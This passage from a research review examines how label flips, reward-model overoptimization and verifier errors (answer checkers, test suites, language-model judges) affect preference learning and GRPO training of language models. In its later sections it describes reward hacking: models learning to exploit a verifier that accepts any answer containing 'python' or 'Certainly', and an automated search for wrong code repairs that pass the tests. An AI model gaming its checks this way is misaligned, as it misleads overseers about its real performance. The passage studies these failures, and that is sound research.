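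The last two methods adjust each comparison separately, according to how well it fits the model in training. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, gives less weight to choices that conflict with the model. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even without added flips, at 53.8% and 52.8%, so undoing the flips can't be the whole explanation for their advantage. PLC-DPO adjusted flipped pairs no more often than chance would predict. RW-DPO did better than chance but detected only about 30% of the flips.

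A single choice is weak evidence of whether it was a mistake, because people who choose honestly also disagree. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true rewards would misclassify at least 1/(1 + e^gap) of them. This minimum is 27% for a reward gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 2.94.

### Flips that depend on the answers

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true reward was a weighted sum of an answer's features. In theory, random label flips shrink all the weights by the same factor, whereas flips tied to one feature change the weights' proportions and therefore their direction. With feature-dependent flips, the uncorrected fit pointed about 34 degrees away from the true direction, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to correct labels. Backward correction brought the weights closer to their true size but left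 the angle at 34 degrees. RW-DPO, the best method tested, reduced the angle only to 32 degrees.

Another approach is to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair and use it in a forward correction. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Human Preferences Flip*, after flipping choices according to features such as answer length. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model then ranked the better answer first in a test set without added flips.

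| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Backward correction | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate estimated for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The new method had a smaller advantage in the quality of the written answers. At 40% flips, a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of the starting model 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the next-best method.

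The test also suits the method, because Xu and colleagues flipped every pair for which a formula gave a high enough value, creating a sharp pattern that a second model could learn. Their length features are the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference between their lengths, which are the same whichever answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that people make more mistakes on long answers, but it isn't designed to detect a preference for longer answers.

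Other methods try to find and repair wrong labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used simulated robots to test one such method, which was designed for randomly flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped at random, a running robot reached an average score of 473. When the same share of labels was flipped on the pairs that the reward model was least able to separate, the robot's average score was 182.

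Mistakes can also be fairly harmless when the two items being compared are similar. In the same study, a small vision-language model labelled pairs of images from a pole-balancing task and got 46% of them wrong. The policy still learned much better than it did when 46% of the labels were flipped at random, because most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the mistakes harm learning.

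### Optimising a flawed reward

Even a small fault in a reward model can matter once training searches for answers with high rewards. The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human labellers, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

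d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the results (this β is not the penalty weight above). The peak is at d = α/(2β).

The labels in this experiment contained no mistakes, because they always favored the answer that scored higher under the gold model. The smaller models' limited data and capacity were enough to cause the fall, so correct labels don't prevent overoptimization.

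Not every error in the learned reward makes the true reward decline as selection increases. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an unrelated bonus for length, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The best of 16 answers by true reward has a true reward 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 1.25 for the best by learned reward. Selecting by learned reward is less efficient, but it still improves the true reward, and choosing from more answers improves it further. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that the decline they saw must have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution or errors that grow as the answers become more unusual.

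*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of such an error. The starting model produces one of two ordinary answers 98% of the time, and the reward model ranks these correctly. The other 2% of the time, it produces a worse answer that the reward model scores highest because of an irrelevant feature. The reward model looks reliable on typical outputs, but training steers the policy towards the rare, worse answer.

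Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods, even after correcting for length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it when the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the score used to check the model's real progress peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used as the reward rose to 72%.

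The question of how much human data helps has a clearer answer since Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the starting model. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Allowing much more divergence than log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

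One experiment varied the amount of data, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve explained about 99% of the variation in the best gains of the two smaller reward models. When random mistakes changed a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. But these mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model, so they averaged out over many comparisons, whereas a shared bias would not.

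Developers can also collect new human choices between the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that this slows overoptimization, though the gains shrink with each round. New choices can expose a previously rare bad answer once the policy starts to produce it often, but only if the labellers recognise it as bad.

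## How often do automatic verifiers err, and in which direction?

Correcting for label errors requires the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b. Researchers have measured one or both for many verifiers used with language models. According to the review by Gupta and Joshi, programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting right ones, test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, and language models acting as judges lean towards accepting. All three patterns have exceptions.

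Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested two kinds of verifier on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

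### Answer-matching programs

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o checked each answer against the answer key, and its decisions closely matched people's on 1,000 examples. The researchers then ran three popular checkers on the answers written by one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers, so b was about 14%.

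The 99% figure is precision, so finding a from it also requires knowing what share of the answers are right. On these results, a is below 0.9% if half are right, but could be as high as 7.8% if nine in ten are.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. An answer counted as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false-negative rate, and this share rises as the graded model improves. For a checker with the MATH-500 rates above, it would be 38.5% if about 86% of all the answers graded were right, and 9% if half were. The most common causes of wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as when the key gave an interval and the answer gave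 an inequality.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests checkers on rewrites of the answer key that preserve its meaning, so every rejection is a mistake and no second judge is needed. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. These percentages depend on the mix of rewrites, so they don't measure how often checkers would wrongly reject a model's own answers. The audit also found false positives from one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

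These errors depend on how an answer is written, so they aren't random in the sense used here. The error rate also varies by subject. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so a correction based on the mathematics rate would be far too small.

Errors on different answers to the same question are also correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite another audit by Xin, which measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to one question. At that correlation, eight answers give about as much information about the average failure rate as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the question.

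### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key for a question is wrong, even a program that compares answers to the key without error rejects every right answer, so b is 1. It also accepts every wrong answer that matches the key, so J is negative if any do and zero otherwise.

Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a dataset are wrong, the comparisons are perfect, and right answers are equally common on every question. All the errors then fall on the questions with wrong keys, so collecting more answers to those questions doesn't average them out. An audit against the truth would find that b is 5%, which could be mistaken for mild random noise.

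Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about database queries. The same study collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were right and had looked wrong only because the answer keys were incomplete or the comparisons had failed.

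In their audits, Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues checked whether answers agreed with the key, so their results measure comparison errors and can miss errors in the key itself.

### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite can catch only the mistakes that its inputs expose. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell, and the largest drop ranged from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts they counted. *OJBench* (2025), a competition programming benchmark, reports that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

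Stricter tests aren't always a reliable reference standard. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. When the researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used an automated search to look for wrong software repairs that pass the tests. The search found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, and Rajan confirmed the errors by running the repairs against the reference solution. This figure counts tasks where a deliberate search can find a gap in the tests, so the share of ordinary wrong repairs that pass could be much lower.

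Some test suites do well on ordinary submissions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a check of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference; only four were wrong. It also cites a 6.5% error rate in a sample of 101 examples from LiveCodeBench. The first figure is a share of accepted programs, so calculating *a* would also require the number of wrong programs the tests rejected.

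*AetherCode* (2025) describes tests that accept every correct program its developers collected and reject every incorrect one. A perfect result on a finite collection still leaves some uncertainty. If a suite rejects all of 100 randomly chosen incorrect programs, its false acceptance rate *a* could still be about 3%, and higher for programs with unfamiliar mistakes.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeContests+* (2025), which evaluates test suites on more than 10,000 problems with submissions known to be correct or incorrect, found many incorrect test cases in the original CodeContests dataset. In Rajan's audit, tests that a language model wrote to close the gaps were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference solution. Adding tests can therefore lower a while raising b.

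Even a proof checker can give the wrong label for the intended problem. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reports 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

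### Reward models and language-model judges

Learned verifiers don't all lean towards accepting answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of two reward models on about 1,494 answers to school mathematics problems, half of which they had made wrong by changing numbers. They tested a third model on programs, adding bugs to make the wrong examples. One of the mathematics models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

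The table also includes a judge from a rubric study that Gupta and Joshi review. The study compared a weak judge's decisions on individual criteria with those of a panel of stronger models.

| Verifier | Material | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programs | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |
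| Weak rubric judge | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak rubric judge | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The direction of a reward model's errors depends partly on the threshold chosen for accepting an answer. El Mansouri and colleagues used a threshold to turn each model's numerical score into a yes or no, and a lower one would accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The error rates might also differ on mistakes that models make naturally, which may not resemble altered numbers.

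Judges can miss many right answers when the comparison is difficult. Huang and colleagues gave several judges only the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters recognised 59% of the right answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. For the best specialised verifier, these figures were 86% and 90%. These cases were unusually hard, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a judge that grades every answer.

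Some judges can also be led to approve empty answers, which means that their false-positive rate depends on what the model submits.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer might hope to reduce these errors by asking several judges to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the effective number of votes from n judges is

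n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while a simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these questions divided the human annotators too, so not every disagreement with the annotators' majority is a clear mistake. But question difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the actual and simulated panels.

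Two other studies calculated effective votes in the same way. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check labels for online shopping data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
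| Hossain and colleagues, smaller open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges were correct on about 92% of cases, but their errors overlapped heavily. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8%.

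The effective number of votes measures how independent the judges are, so a panel can have more effective votes without being more accurate. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three frontier judges in the table was still more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In the shopping study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, while Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same company and those from different companies.

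Shared errors also distort the agreement-based estimates of a and b described earlier. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

### Error rates change with the graded model

Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to judge the answers without seeing an answer key. The questions included 2,347 mathematics problems. To determine which answers were correct, the researchers used a program and a language model to compare them with the key.

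One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it accepted every right answer from both models, J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. If a developer kept correcting for the old rate, reporting 0.88 would then earn the best expected score for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

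Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models' wrong answers tend to be consistent throughout. How often judges rejected correct answers depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi report a rate of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Judges often solved the problem themselves to compare answers, and their own solutions were more likely to be wrong on hard problems.

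Checkers that use an answer key can also do worse on stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger reasoning models, partly because those models solved problems whose answers were more complicated.

These studies compare different models, and less evidence exists on how the rates change while one model is training. Xu and colleagues found that false negatives made up about 20% of all answers on average during training. The share of questions with at least one false negative grew to about half, but this was a running total, so it would have grown even with a constant error rate. In the rubric study, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge but showed no such trend under a strong one. False positives from the original MBPP tests didn't become more common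 over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

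## What do random verifier errors do to reinforcement learning?

Random errors in the record change the best report for a forecaster who states a probability. They do less harm when the reward is for right answers, because a model choosing an answer only has to rank the options by their chance of being right, and random errors preserve that ranking when J is positive. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns the reward 73% of the time, and one with a 50% chance earns it 45% of the time, so the better answer still earns more on average.

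The best policy is therefore the same as with a perfect verifier. But training may not reach that policy, and verifier errors can affect how close training gets.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many developers train models on a verifier's rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16, and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Most versions also use clipping, which limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Some also use the penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model.

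Let t be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let t̄ be the share of right answers in the group. The answer's average reward is a + Jt and the group's is a + Jt̄, so the difference is

J(t − t̄).

Subtracting the group average therefore removes a and leaves J times the signal that a perfect verifier would give.

If q is the share of answers that the verifier rewards, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Rad and colleagues show that after dividing by σ, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The table shows this gap for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

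| Share of answers that are right | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, with errors | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 17% |

When nearly every answer is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly every answer the same reward. The standard deviation of the rewards is then small, and dividing by it magnifies the effect of the few real mistakes. An error-prone verifier still gives different rewards to equally good answers, so most of this magnification disappears.

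### Slower learning, no learning or collapse

Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict the average course of training. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, has no tendency to rise or fall if J is zero, and falls towards zero if J is negative. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. The prediction assumes that the model sometimes answers the question correctly at the start, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce.

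Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training needs about 1/J times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, so J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps. Their full equation implies a larger increase when the target accuracy is high. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, 1/J is about 1.4, but going from 50% to 90% accuracy takes 1.7 times as many steps, and going from 50% to 99% takes 3.3 times as many.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped the test results at random and used no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The table shows average accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

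| J | a | b | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. The models with noisier rewards were still behind when training stopped, so the results don't show that every verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy. The collapse at J = −0.1 may have a second cause. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write answers that exceed the length limit, which automatically score zero, adding false negatives.

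At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The formula J/σ can explain this for a model that is usually wrong. If 13% of answers are right, the gap is 1.55 when the verifier's only error is rejecting right answers, and 0.68 when its only error is accepting wrong ones, because the stray rewards increase σ. With groups of eight, as in this experiment, the gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60. When the verifier rejects so many right answers, most groups of that size contain no rewarded answer, and the model learns nothing from them. By the same formula, false negatives do more harm when the model is usually right. The common advice that false positives are worse may therefore depend on how good the model already is, at least when errors are random.

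### How much flipping can a model tolerate?

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that training can tolerate frequent random errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards for a random share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, J was 0.2, but accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, against a peak of 75.85% when the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

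In another experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its answers became too long for the space allowed. This makes the 72% less impressive. If the model can reach 70% with no check on its answers, it doesn't need much information from the verifier, so its tolerance of flips may not carry over to tasks where it has more to learn.

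Other models are less tolerant of verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. One possible reason is that a weaker model produces fewer right answers for the verifier to reward. If only 5% of answers are right and the verifier flips 30% of rewards, about 89% of the rewarded answers are wrong. The updates still favour right answers on average, but a short run can easily push the model towards wrong ones.

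The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect single answers or whole groups. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to do little beyond slowing training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that flips of single answers do more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi's account, flipping 10% of single answers lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2 points.

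GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the average signal is multiplied by exactly J. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping them all gives eight equal rewards of zero, and the group has no effect. But if the verifier wrongly rejects one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each, so the update pushes the model away from a right answer. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of right answers, and these misleading updates become more common.

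El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that random errors make GRPO converge to a strictly worse policy, which seems to contradict the prediction that errors only slow it down.

### Budgets, penalties and clipping

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of this conflict to differences in training setup. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, and didn't use clipping.

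When the training budget is fixed, slower learning means lower final accuracy. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, in the time it takes a model trained with a perfect verifier to go from 50% to 90% accuracy, the same model trained with a verifier with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 reaches only about 83%. More training would close this gap.

Longer training wouldn't close the gap that a penalty creates. If β is the weight of the penalty, and the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best policy's odds of a right answer are the starting odds times e^(J/β). Suppose the model starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.25. The best policy is then right 93% of the time with a perfect verifier, 80% with J = 0.7 and 36% with J = 0.2. If β is only 0.02, all three figures are above 99.9%, so a very weak penalty lowers accuracy very little. For GRPO itself, Rad and colleagues also find that a penalty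 makes the final accuracy depend on J. Their prediction that errors don't affect the final accuracy applies only without a penalty.

Random errors make individual updates unreliable, and clipping can protect a model from a few large, misleading steps. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping hardly affects the average direction of learning when the steps are small. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the model trained on uncorrected noisy rewards gained about 6 points, so part of the loss they reported probably came from their setup.

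These differences don't explain every result. Llama's collapse happened without a penalty, and Gupta and Joshi report other losses that seem to depend on the model. In a controlled arithmetic task, Egashira and colleagues found that random errors mostly delayed learning, but the OLMo model finished with lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Noise can also damage abilities outside the task. In a study by Cai and colleagues that used random and format-dependent errors, a Llama model's score on a school science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when the rewards weren't corrected for the errors.

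All these predictions assume the errors are random. If a model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes, J is a poor predictor of what training will do, as Egashira and colleagues found.

### When coin tosses raise the score

A verifier that tosses a coin has a = b = 0.5, so J is zero and its rewards should teach the model nothing. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

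Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.6, but from 0.01 only to about 0.012. Even random updates might therefore strengthen behaviors that are already common. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing code without running it. The share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90% during training on spurious rewards.

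Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give strong evidence against this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, but the reduced variety didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### Had the model seen the test?

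Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem word for word.

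Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Reversed rewards, for which J is −1, quickly made the model worse at arithmetic, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts.

Evidence from inside the model also points to memory. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained on incorrect rewards. The model got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons, Yan and colleagues could raise or lower its score on problems it had probably memorised. The model also improved slightly on a clean test, but it improved on the same questions whichever reward they used, which suggests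 that it had learned to present its answers better.

Some of the 21.4 points may reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to their paper, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among the papers whose reported scores they compare with official or standardised ones.

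A good prompt is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring gains. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) uses one with a model of about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics. The model scored 18.3% when prompted with three worked examples and 44.4% after training with an exact grader, so the study measures the harm from flipped rewards against a possible gain of 26.1 points.

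### Was the ability already there?

Memorised test problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also helped a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training without clipping became unstable. Memorisation may have helped, because this model's predecessors also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. But a smaller Qwen-Math model that had possibly seen the test too didn't make similar gains.

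Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from coin-toss rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. This can explain why stronger models suffer less damage, but not why they improve, because right answers have an average advantage of zero when rewards are random, however many the model writes.

The best evidence that random rewards can improve a model without leaked problems comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its original training, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic questions. The version saved at the end of general training on text answered 2.5% of the questions correctly. Correct rewards added 79.5 points to that score on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The version saved shortly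 after the developers began training on more selective, task-focused material started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

The eight runs varied widely, and the four that ended between 59.0% and 77.5% accounted for the average gain. That gain of 26.8 points was also the largest among 12 saved versions from this later stage. The average effect of random rewards on the other versions went as low as a loss of 11.8 points, and only three of the 12 gained more than 10 points on average.

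Mao and colleagues also trained two of the saved versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version improved more regardless of which version had written the answers, gaining 4.5 points versus 0.6 in one comparison and 13.7 versus 2.9 in the other. The quality of the answers therefore can't fully explain the gains, which must also depend on the model being trained.

The prompt also matters. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, that the effect of spurious rewards depends on the prompts used in training.

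These results favour the view that random rewards sometimes bring out abilities the model already has. On MATH-500, one of those abilities is probably recalling the answers. Clipping may affect how this happens, but it isn't required. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be as shallow as a more reliable way of producing answers.

It is still unclear why updates that favour no particular answer help more than they hurt. Part of the reason may be that a model starting at 13.5% can gain far more than it can lose, so widely scattered results can raise the average. But this can't explain why some versions of OLMo-2 got worse on average, or why models that started above 50% improved.

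The anomaly doesn't overturn the J-based analysis, because Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Any gain must therefore come from the model and its prompts. But the anomaly makes many experiments on noisy rewards harder to interpret, because a model that improves with a useless verifier will also seem robust to a bad one. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family, using problems written after the model's training data was collected, and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

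## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors?

Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "python". Before training, a model answers 20% of questions correctly, and 5% of its wrong answers contain the word. An audit would find a = 0.05, b = 0 and J = 0.95. Random errors at these rates would barely slow training, but these errors are systematic, so a can change as the model's answers change.

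At first, the verifier accepts 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every 100. All 24 earn the same reward, so suppose training makes both kinds more likely by the same factor until the model writes only accepted answers. Right answers then make up 20/24, or 83%. Every remaining wrong answer contains the word, so a has risen to 1 and J has fallen to 0.

A language model's accuracy can end up much lower than 83%, because the model learns general habits as well as individual answers. The single habit of writing "python" earns the reward on every question, whereas right answers differ from question to question. If the model is right with probability p when it answers normally, adopting the habit raises its average reward from p to 1. Once it always uses the word, all its answers earn the same reward and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. Its accuracy is then the fraction of questions it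 still answers correctly while using the word.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. They then repeated the training with different errors planted in the verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions.

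| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that don't use that format | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
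| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

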